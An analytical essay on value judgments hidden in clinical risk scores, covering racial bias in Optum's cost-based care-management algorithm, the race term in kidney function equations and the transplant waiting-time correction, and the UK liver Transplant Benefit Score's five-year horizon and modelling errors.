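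Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. To estimate how this affected who got places, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

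### Why an accurate forecast understated need

The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The score was well calibrated for spending, and about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

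Illness leads to spending only when a patient gets treatment. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and bias among doctors.

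If Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, then Black patients with the same predicted costs as white patients must be sicker. More accurate predictions could not have fixed this, because the lower spending was real.

A quick check might well have missed the bias. Black patients in the study had more chronic conditions on average (1.9 against 1.2), so their average costs were higher and their scores slightly higher. The bias appears only in comparisons between patients who have the same score or are equally ill.

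A worked example from Optum's material shows how treatment raises a score. *Predictive Models* (Wickstrom, 2011), a slide presentation by a vice-president of the company's OptumInsight division, lists how much each entry in a patient's record added to the forecast in one version of Impact Pro. The first man in the table is Wickstrom's example. The second is an invented patient who is just as ill but has had less treatment, perhaps because he cannot take time off work.

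| Entry in the record | First man | Second man |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 55 to 64 | $2,720 | $2,720 |
| Diabetes, including added severity | $4,854 | $4,854 |
| Heart failure, including added severity | $4,265 | $4,265 |
| Frequent recent care for heart failure | $6,030 | $0 |
| Recent hospital stay for diabetes | $10,423 | $0 |
| Predicted cost next year | $28,292 | $11,839 |

Both forecasts could be right, because whatever kept the second man away from doctors last year will probably keep his bills down next year too. But if the programme has one place left, the first man gets it. A hospital stay is often a sign of worse illness, so giving it weight makes sense when people have equal access to care but is misleading when they don't.

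### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. The models used the same method, left out race, and differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers tested each model on patients who were not in its training data, and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

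| Target | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two, so a developer comparing them on accuracy would have had little reason to think the choice mattered. Yet the proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last.

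People often confuse the 26.7% in this table with the 46.5% from the earlier simulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, credits a change of target with the rise to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no model can know in advance. Changing the target raises the figure from 14.1% to 26.7%, which is still a large increase.

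Doctors made most of the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected the score only slightly. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from within the same bands of the score would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band would have given 26.9%. Doctors could consider only the patients they saw, and administrative rules also affected who joined, so this is an imperfect test of their judgment. Still, it suggests that having a person review the score before making the decision is weak protection against a badly chosen target.

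### An error or an undeclared aim?

There is a reasonable case for predicting cost. Insurance claims record it for every patient in the same unit, whereas health has no single precise measure. Sicker people also generally cost more. Predicting cost was standard practice too. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Care management is also partly meant to save money. The patients in the study had contracts that passed some of the financial risk of their care to the hospital, so the hospital had its own reason to look for expensive patients.

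If the hospital wanted to find its sickest patients, using cost as the target was a mistake, and the remedy was a better measure of illness. But a hospital that wanted to save money might deliberately pass over a sick patient who spends little. That would be a value judgment that put savings ahead of illness, and neither doctors nor patients could have seen it in a number called "risk".

Total cost is a poor target even for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management tends to raise spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that wanted savings should therefore have looked for patients with high avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable cost captured more of them than the model trained on total cost (21.5% against 18.7%), and it also selected more Black patients. Total cost is the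 right target for other jobs, such as setting premiums and financial reserves, a distinction that *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) also draws.

An Optum spokesman told the site Massive Science, for its 2020 story *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, that one health system had used the algorithm incorrectly. He said it was for modelling future costs, not for helping doctors make decisions about care. Obermeyer agreed that it predicted cost equally well for both groups but denied that the misuse was unusual. He said everyone knew that it predicted cost and "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk".

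The company's marketing supports Obermeyer. Wickstrom's slides label the model that predicts future costs "Care Management" and describe Impact Pro as able to identify people "at greatest risk for future healthcare problems". On an undated product page, Optum offers to find the individuals "who will benefit most" from health management programmes. But the slides also show that users get much more than one number, including missed tests and lapsed prescriptions. The model also did more than project last year's bill. In one of Wickstrom's cases, a man who had cost $21,700 and had recently had a heart attack was forecast to cost $34,020, while a man who had cost $25,400, with many visits for a wrist condition, was forecast to cost $15,120.

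On this evidence, the cost target was mainly an error. The score was meant to find people with complex health needs, and nobody seems to have defended ranking patients by spending as a goal in itself. But the error lasted because the industry was used to measuring cost and hospitals had a financial interest in it. This makes it hard to tell a mistake from an unstated aim. Court risk scores that use arrests as a stand-in for crime have a similar problem.

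### Present illness or capacity to benefit

Replacing cost with "health need" still requires a value judgment, because people can mean different things by need. The count of chronic conditions gives every condition equal weight, although the hospital's list included both heart failure and an underactive thyroid. A patient with three mild conditions would therefore rank above a patient with two life-threatening ones.

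The count can also understate illness among people who see doctors less, because undiagnosed conditions aren't recorded. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis among the common faults of medical data. If the second man in the example had never been diagnosed with heart failure, he would count as having one condition and the first man two. Changing the target to chronic conditions would then reduce his disadvantage but not remove it.

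The sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals assume they are, because it is easier to forecast who will be sickest than to estimate what would happen to each patient with and without the programme.

Suppose a place in the programme would lower the second man's chance of an emergency hospital stay from 30% to 15%. A third man is much sicker, and a place would lower his chance from 60% to 55%. Ranking by illness puts the third man first, but ranking by benefit puts the second man first, because 100 places for people like him would prevent 15 hospital stays, compared with five for people like the third man. Someone might still prefer to help the third man because he is worse off, and people could disagree about that even if better data corrected the percentages.

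Trials can show whether such programmes work. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) reports a trial at 48 UCLA Health clinics in California, which introduced care management for patients whom an AI system had identified as at risk, and potentially preventable hospital admissions fell. This is good evidence that the selected patients benefited on average, but it does not show that those with the highest scores benefited most.

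### The developer's response and later work

After finishing the analysis, Obermeyer's team contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The team and the company then kept the same features and training method but replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Choosing how much health counts relative to cost in any such index is also a value judgment. The researchers kept working with the company without pay, hoping to build a better version into a future release.

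Optum publicly thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a *Nature* news story that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It said that the cost model was only one of many things hospitals should consider, along with doctors' expertise. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019) quotes a letter in which New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. A year later, STAT News found similar problems in several other algorithms used in American hospitals, as the Health Policy Institute of Ohio reported.

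*Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a review from June 2026, says that researchers still often use spending or the number of medical visits to measure health. Even research on how to choose targets can have this problem. Zhang and Coston based the healthcare task in their test of language models on synthetic data from the Obermeyer study. They kept cost as the outcome, while noting that it is an imperfect measure of need, so even a model that passed the test perfectly would have ranked patients by spending. When the newer models were given no guidance, 40% of their responses mentioned that the programme itself could have changed past participants' costs but included code that ignored this.

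*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a measure meant to catch a bad target early by showing how readily a model can learn an outcome for each group of patients. In a sample of 1,024 records, AEquity differed between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was cost, but not when it was active chronic conditions. The researchers already knew which target was at fault, so this was an easier test than a hospital with a new score would face.

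Another option is to keep the outcomes separate. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) presents a statistical framework that can treat a patient's future illnesses and future costs as two outcomes. In its healthcare example, enrolling a healthy person and leaving out a very sick one both count as errors, regardless of what either person's care costs.

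## The race term in the kidney function equation

The equations that American laboratories used to estimate kidney function explicitly included race, unlike the Optum algorithm, which left race out and still understated how ill Black patients were. Researchers could check the equations' results against a direct measurement. The equations estimate a quantity rather than the chance of an outcome, but doctors used them much like risk scores, with cutoffs for diagnosis, referral and transplant.

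### From creatinine to a place on the list

Kidney function equations estimate the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly takes an infusion and carefully timed blood and urine samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, list other things that affect creatinine, including muscle mass, diet, pregnancy and some drugs. Two people with the same creatinine level can therefore have quite different kidney function, and the equations use age and sex to allow for some of this.

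An equation published in 1999 added race. Its developers had data on 1,628 kidney patients from a study of diet and blood pressure. Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients of the same age and sex with the same measured GFR, so the developers multiplied the estimate for Black patients by about 1.21. A 2009 equation, based on more than 8,000 people, reduced the multiplier to 1.159. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

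eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × (1.159 if Black).

The "e" stands for "estimated", and the result is in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the creatinine part of the equation is 0.187 and the age part is 0.676, which gives an estimate of 141 × 0.187 × 0.676 = 17.8. If his record lists him as Black, the equation multiplies this by 1.159, and his estimate rises to 20.7.

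The American transplant system has a cutoff between those two numbers. Adults on the list start to earn waiting time when their GFR is 20 or less, or when they start dialysis (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*). More waiting time gives a patient higher priority for a kidney. With the race term, this man earns no waiting time until his creatinine reaches 3.70, whereas a white man his age qualifies at 3.27.

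Suppose his estimate falls by two points a year. An estimate of 20 with the term corresponds to 17.3 without it, so he qualifies about 16 months late. Most guidelines recommend a transplant evaluation once the estimate is below 30, according to *Association between estimated time with low glomerular filtration rate*. An estimate of 30 with the term corresponds to 25.9 without it, so he may also see a transplant team about two years late. Waiting time starts with dialysis whatever the estimate is, so the term mainly hurt patients who could have joined the list, or even had a transplant, before they needed dialysis.

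### The dispute over the term

The statistical defence of the race term is that it made the estimates fit better. In the data behind the 2009 equation, Black participants had a measured GFR 15.9% higher on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. With the term, the equation had no systematic error for either group in those data. Dropping it made a clear difference to measured accuracy, unlike some features of the Allegheny child welfare score, which developers could drop with barely any change.

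*Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* argues that the multiplier implied only that Black people had more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function, not that they had better kidneys. The paper attributes this to muscle mass, which one national survey found to be 11% greater on average in Black Americans than in white Americans. On this view, leaving out race creates an error that the data could have corrected, as leaving out sex does when predicting reoffending.

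Critics object that race is a social category and a poor guide to a person's biology. In the 1999 study, staff assigned race by skin colour, and the analysis counted 87 Hispanic people, 17 Asian people and 23 others as white. Mohottige and colleagues report that equations with the race term performed poorly in Ghana and South Africa, and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. These findings are strong evidence against the idea that the term captured a biological trait of Black people in general. They are weaker evidence against using the term as a local correction, because a social category can still predict creatinine in the population where researchers measured it.

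The cause of the difference was also uncertain. The 1999 developers cited earlier studies of muscle mass, which Mohottige and colleagues criticise for unrepresentative samples and poor measurements. *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* describes a study of dialysis patients in which racial differences in creatinine persisted after adjusting for water inside the body's cells, a stand-in for muscle. Asian patients had almost as much creatinine as Black patients, yet the 1999 and 2009 equations did not adjust for them. If muscle explains the difference, race is a crude way to measure it, since a thin Black man got the same 15.9% increase as a muscular one.

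The most practical objection was that the term delayed care for people who already had worse kidney disease. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Andrew Levey, first author on the 2009 equation, and several colleagues argued in 2020 for "a more cautious approach" that would keep the estimates accurate and avoid disadvantaging any racial group. MDedge contrasted their view with that of another kidney specialist, Nwamaka Eneanya, who said, "No one ever thought about the repercussions of using race."

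### How the 2021 equation moved the error

In 2021 the research team behind the 2009 equation fitted a new equation, without race, to the same data, and the main American kidney organisations recommended it. The team tested several equations on 4,050 other people with directly measured GFR. The table shows the median error in each group, in millilitres per minute.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
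|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race term | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For Black participants, the 2021 equation replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of almost the same size, and for everyone else it made a small overestimate larger. The share of Black participants whose estimate was within 30% of their measured GFR rose from 85.1% to 87.2%, but the share whose estimate put them in the correct stage of kidney disease fell from 63.2% to 61.8%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Among other participants, the first share fell by three points and the second by two.

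Both equations without race leave the same gap of about 7.5 points between the two groups' errors, and differ only in how much of the error falls on each group. Deleting the race term puts almost all of it on Black patients. According to *CYSTATIN C*, the European federation of clinical laboratories has chosen this option because Black people make up a smaller share of Europe's population.

The 2021 equation splits the error roughly in half between Black patients and other patients, and the split depends on who was in the data. When the developers varied the share of Black participants from 0% to 100%, the gap between the two groups stayed the same, but each group's share of the error changed. The mix of participants therefore acts as a weight, as copying the sepsis cases did for the invented hospital. Black people made up 31.5% of the data, compared with about 13% of American adults. If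 the developers had matched the adult population, which might have seemed the neutral choice, Black patients would have had more of the error.

The test provides little evidence about patients close to needing a transplant, because only 14 of its 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. The equations also differ by fewer points when kidney function is low, because the race term multiplies the estimate. The 2021 equation gives the 55-year-old man an estimate of 19.1, whatever his race. All men of his age now reach the cut point of 20 at a creatinine level of 3.47, which is earlier than before for Black men and later for other men.

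### Correcting the waiting list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, banned estimates with a race term from 27 July 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did not help Black patients already on the list who had lost waiting time. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to restore that time, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. From January 2023, hospitals had to search old medical records for evidence that Black patients on their lists would have qualified earlier without the race term, and ask the network to backdate their waiting time.

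In the first year, 13,528 patients received credit for extra waiting time (Howell, 2024, *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*). The median credit was 1.7 years and the largest was 21 years. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a total of 51,061 years of credit, and 7,484 of them had received a kidney.

A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (summarised in HealthDay, 2026) followed 181,314 transplant candidates. When the correction began, the transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, while the rate for other candidates did not change significantly. The study was not a randomised trial, but an increase in only the group that received the credits is fairly good evidence that the credits worked.

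The evidence that the 2022 ban helped Black candidates is weaker. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, compared people listed in the year before the ban with people listed in the year after it. The chance of receiving a deceased donor's kidney within a year rose from 23.7% to 26.9% for Black candidates. But it rose about as much for Asian candidates, from 18.0% to 21.3%, and the ban was not meant to help them. The later period also overlapped with the waiting time correction.

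L. Ebony Boulware, who co-wrote the 2023 review of race in kidney estimates, wrote in a commentary on the *JAMA Internal Medicine* study that the findings suggest the correction "did not harm individuals of other races". That is a reasonable reading of the average rates, but overall transplant rates were rising at the time. Kidneys are scarce, so a patient who moves up the list may still get one that would otherwise have gone to somebody else. The justification for the correction is that the waiting time belonged to the Black patients in the first place, which holds even if others have to wait longer.

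After the initial jump, the transplant rate for Black candidates slowly declined. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* quotes Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund, who says that the policy made up for a historical wrong and that getting onto the list remains the challenge. Making up for that wrong cannot fully explain the decline, because the rate for other candidates fell at the same pace.

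Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any credit. Some had not needed it, because doctors diagnosed their kidney disease only after their kidneys had failed. Others lacked the laboratory records to prove their case. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital and found that 109 received credit and 104 lacked the necessary records. Because the correction relies on old blood tests, it does least for people who rarely saw a doctor. Some patients have sued. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia allowed a Black veteran's discrimination lawsuit over inflated kidney scores to proceed, according to *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit* (Caulder, 2026).

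### Which error is worse?

For Black patients, the 2009 equation typically gives an estimate 3.7 points too high, and the 2021 equation typically gives one 3.6 points too low. Because the errors are nearly equal in size, the choice between the equations depends on how each error affects people.

Overestimating kidney function can hide disease and delay a transplant. Underestimating it can lead doctors to diagnose disease in a healthy person, or to withhold a useful drug because it is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. The same patient might benefit from a low estimate when joining the transplant list but be harmed by it when starting a new medicine. No single weighting of the two errors suits both decisions, but clinicians increasingly use the same equation for both. In June 2026 a group of American pharmacy organisations and the National Kidney Foundation (2026) called for doctors and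 pharmacists to use the 2021 equation in decisions about medication too.

For transplants, the 2009 equation arguably made the worse error. Black patients were already more likely to lose their kidneys and less likely to get a transplant, and the race term made them wait longer. The case is less clear for diagnosis. The developers' figures imply that switching to the 2021 equation adds about 620,000 Black adults to the number of Americans classed as having chronic kidney disease and removes about 3.15 million other adults. Some of those removed will avoid a false diagnosis, and others will miss treatment they need. Whether finding disease earlier in Black patients justifies that missed treatment is a value judgment, and a laboratory report that gives only the estimate doesn't show that anyone has made it.

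Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine makes the choice about race less important. The kidneys filter both substances from the blood, but cystatin C levels depend less on muscle and diet. When the developers combined the two and left out race, the equation underestimated GFR by a median of 0.1 for Black participants and overestimated it by 2.9 for others. About 90% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured GFR. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which pooled several studies, found the same average error in both groups for equations that use both substances, although the figure for Black participants was imprecise.

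A large English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found no evidence that equations with cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for black participants than for white ones. But removing the race term from the older equations did not significantly reduce accuracy for black participants, so the American argument for the term may not hold in England.

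All these comparisons require data on race, even when the equation doesn't use it. According to Lapid, the researchers who studied the waiting time correction warned that recent efforts to stop collecting this data in the national kidney disease registry would make unequal access to transplants harder to monitor.

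## The British score that ranks patients for liver transplants

The UK ranks most adults who need a liver by the Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer they are likely to live with a transplant than without one. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has used the score since March 2018 to offer livers from brain-dead donors. Before then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and the centres chose among their own patients by need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues.

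### The formula

When a liver becomes available, a computer scores every patient with a compatible blood group and a weight within 20 kilograms of the donor's. One statistical model estimates the patient's survival with that particular liver, and another estimates survival without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a slide presentation from the time of the launch, defines the score as the area between the two survival curves over five years:

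score = ∫₀⁵ S_T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_L(t) dt.

S_T(t) is the chance of surviving t years after the transplant, and S_L(t) is the chance of surviving t years on the list without one. The area under each survival curve up to year five is the expected number of years lived in that time, so the score is the number of years of life a transplant is expected to add over those five years.

In 2018, the models used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 about the patient and six about the donor. The current facts include the patient's age, disease, blood tests and any tumours, and the donor's age, diabetes and cause of death. In both models, "survival" can end with events other than death. The transplant model also counts failure of the new liver, and the waiting list model also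 counts removal from the list because the patient has become too ill.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, which the surgeon can decline. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers the years to September 2025, except the first wave of COVID-19. Of the 4,419 livers that reached this stage, 2,389 went to patients who were offered them through the ranking. Many of the others went to centres that could choose the recipient.

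### Five years for a patient of 30 and a patient of 60

Suppose two patients could both use the same liver. Without it, the 30-year-old has a death rate of 0.30 a year and the 60-year-old a rate of 0.40. With it, the rates are 0.02 and 0.05. If a death rate h stays constant, the expected number of years lived in the next T years is

(1 − e^(−hT)) / h.

Over five years, the 30-year-old can expect to live 4.76 years with the transplant and 2.59 without it, a gain of 2.17. The 60-year-old can expect to live 4.42 years with it and 2.16 without it, a gain of 2.26, and therefore gets the liver. The table repeats the calculation for longer periods.

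| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 60-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| 10 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| 20 | 13.16 | 10.14 |
| No limit | 46.67 | 17.50 |

The order reverses between six and seven years. In reality, death rates rise with age, so the bottom rows exaggerate both gains. On these figures, though, the five-year limit leaves out 95% of the younger patient's gain and 87% of the older patient's. Most people do well in the first five years after a transplant whatever their age, so the ranking depends heavily on who is more likely to die without one, which here is the older patient.

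A five-year limit gives full weight to each year of life in the first five years and none to any year after that. Survival data can't show that this weighting is right. There are serious arguments for it, such as that distant forecasts are unreliable, or that a public service should not rank people by how long they have left. A longer period would favour the young, but it would also count against anyone with another illness that shortens life. People who accept these arguments might choose five years deliberately, but someone who sees only the score can't tell that anyone made such a choice. Even the 2025 policy describes the score as a difference in expected survival without mentioning the five years.

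### Who chose the period

Doctors, statisticians and patient groups discussed ranking by benefit for years. NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group set up a working group in 2007, and a consensus conference in 2012 favoured ranking by benefit but asked for further work. A new working group, formed in November 2013, was instructed to find the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. It recommended the benefit score a year later. After patient groups and others had scrutinised the score, the advisory group approved it in principle in May 2015.

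The launch slides describe all these stages but do not mention any alternative to the five-year period. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, also states the period without giving a reason. Responsibility for the choice therefore lies with the working group and the advisory group that approved its proposal, but their published reasoning is about benefit and does not address how many years of it to count.

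In April 2025, seven liver charities wrote in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the designers had set the limit because they lacked longer-term data, and that it "underestimates the benefit for younger people". Their explanation is plausible, because the designers used transplants from 2006 to 2012 and took the records from the registry in July 2014. They could therefore follow the earliest patients for about eight years and the latest for less than two.

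But the service did make estimates where it lacked other data. Few patients stay on the waiting list for more than two years, because most have had a transplant, died or left by then. When the service revised the score, it used published studies to fill in the rest of the five-year waiting list curve. It could have extended the transplant curve in a similar way. At the time of the revision, it also had up to 15 years of records for its earliest transplant patients, yet it kept the five-year limit.

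### Errors in the predictions

Some complaints about the score concern predictions that were wrong or based on very little evidence, rather than the time limit.

Patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer treated with transplants, received few offers after the launch. In the scheme's first full financial year, they made up 21% of the patients in the service's analysis but received 12% of the transplants. One cause was an obscure setting in the waiting list model. Estimated death rates on the list varied with the year patients joined, so the designers had to assign new patients to a past year. They picked the earliest year in each dataset, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. The estimated death rate for 2006 was the highest of the seven years in its dataset, while the rate for 2009 was about half that for 2010 and two-fifths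 of that for 2011. The setting therefore made patients without cancer seem at higher risk than in any other year of their dataset, and cancer patients seem at lower risk than in two of the other three years in theirs.

The service tested alternatives by replaying that first year with 1,194 patients and 559 livers. It reported the results in a companion paper, also titled *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021). With the original settings, a cancer patient ranked first for 26 livers. Changing only the year assigned to cancer patients, from 2009 to 2011, raised this to 104. The dataset had only 660 cancer patients, so the differences between years were very uncertain, but they had a large effect on who would be offered a liver.

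The working group then chose between 14 versions of the score. It rejected versions that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers or for more than 21%, their share of the list. This was a value judgment about fair access, made while adjusting a formula meant to maximise benefit. The version it recommended put cancer patients first for 15% of livers. In the simulations, this version led to 48 deaths or removals and 3,886 patient-years of life, compared with 49 and 4,086 under the original settings. A version that kept the old model of survival after transplant produced even fewer patient-years (3,836), so the new model did not cause the loss of 200. The group had good reason to distrust the original settings, but it also accepted fewer estimated patient-years in total in return for a more even distribution.

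The revised score, which took effect on 4 October 2022, created a new problem by lowering patients' scores for being in hospital. In the 2021 estimates for patients without cancer, being in hospital was associated with a 45% lower death rate on the waiting list, after adjusting for the other features. The estimates also gave inpatients a 20% higher risk after a transplant, and both figures lowered their scores. But in the year that the service had replayed, 12% of inpatients died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 4% of outpatients. The service set the factor for being in hospital to zero on 23 May 2023. Two months earlier, a group of liver researchers had called the algorithm's output "implausible" in the title of a letter in the *Lancet*. The charities cite that letter when discussing the scheme's unintended effect on cancer patients.

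Even without such faults, the score is much less precise than the five decimal places used in the policy suggest. The methods paper reports a concordance statistic for the transplant models, a version of AUC for survival times. It was 0.62 for the original model for patients without cancer and 0.70 for the original model for patients with cancer. It was 0.60 for both revised models.

### The effect on younger patients

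Better data could correct the errors about cancer and hospital stays. The score's treatment of younger patients is harder to classify, because both the predictions and the time limit contribute to it.

*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the score came into use, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones. Deaths soon after joining the list fell, and death rates became similar across ages. Someone who thinks a waiting list is mainly meant to keep people alive until a liver arrives would call that a success.

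Attia and colleagues then modelled how the score treats people of different ages. They found that many younger patients with severe disease had a smaller predicted benefit than older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list. The time limit alone probably does not explain this, because people who are too well to need a transplant should gain little from one within five years. The model also seems to overstate what some older patients would gain.

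The service's own simulation shows how the 2022 revision was likely to affect each age group.

| Age | Patients | Died or became too ill | Received a transplant | Transplants in the simulation of the recommended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 1% | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 6% | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 2% | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 5% | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 7% | 55% | 63% |
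| 70 and over | 15 | 13% | 33% | 80% |

The simulation gave every liver to the top-ranked patient, but real surgeons sometimes decline offers, so the last two columns are not a pure before-and-after comparison. The working group still expected older patients to receive more livers. It attributed this to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older, and recommended the change anyway.

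The low death rates among patients under 30 and in their forties support the service's approach, at least over a year. But the simulation could not show what younger patients might lose later, because it took expected survival from the same five-year models. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old die while waiting, the table counts each as one death, and the patient-years also omit the decades the younger one might have lived.

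Counting deaths also leaves out what waiting is like. The charities quote a patient who had a transplant at 27 and who, after a couple of years of waiting for it, had planned how to "end it all" if life got any worse. A patient like this can score badly because the disease is slow to kill. Each year that someone is expected to survive without a transplant lowers the score, however miserable that year is.

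### Benefit, need and a fair share of life

Even if the predictions were perfect and everyone agreed on the number of years to count, people could still object to giving each liver to whoever would gain the most from it. The Optum case raised a similar question about whether need means present illness or capacity to benefit, but it is easier to add places in a care programme than to increase the supply of livers.

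Before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant compared four rules by simulating what would have happened to 1,287 patients in 2013.

| Who gets the liver | Deaths or removals | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangements at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| The patient with the shortest survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
| The patient with the longest survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
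| The patient with the largest gain | 48 | 5,262 |

The service told doctors that the new scheme could save 45 more lives a year, the difference between 93 and 48. Ranking by need would have saved just as many. Ranking by benefit gained 75 more patient-years than ranking by need, or about 1.4%. That gain is worth having if nothing else differs, but it is small given that ranking by benefit requires two uncertain forecasts instead of one.

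Results under the scheme have been less impressive than the simulation. Before it began, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the periods since, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so these figures don't prove that the score failed, but they give little support to the claim that it would halve deaths.

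Ranking by need alone would still put the invented 60-year-old first, because that patient is more likely to die without a transplant. Ranking by waiting time would favour whichever patient joined the list earlier. It requires no forecast, but it can put someone stable ahead of someone close to death, and it favours patients who are referred early, as the race term in the kidney equation showed. Another view is that everyone should have a chance at a normal lifespan. The 30-year-old would then have the stronger claim even if both patients stood to gain ten years. Counting more years of benefit would often help the young, but it would not satisfy someone who holds this view, because it ignores the years a person has already had.

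British policy already uses several of these rules. Patients in the most urgent category get livers in the order they registered. Patients with certain rare conditions also queue by waiting time, and about 10% of the livers that reach the elective list are reserved for them by random draw. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped go to transplant centres, most of which choose the patient in greatest need. Benefit therefore decides only some allocations, and choosing which patients and livers each rule covers is also a value judgment.

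In 2025 the service reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report that September, describes the draft's main recommendations. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease usually diagnosed in fairly young adults. The draft proposed a need-based score that would include quality of life, and said that age should not be "an unadjusted variable". It also proposed an appeals process and a tool people could use to calculate scores. The charity supported all of this, but warned that a need-based score would be fair only if it covered more than the risk of death. It also objected that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not taken effect.

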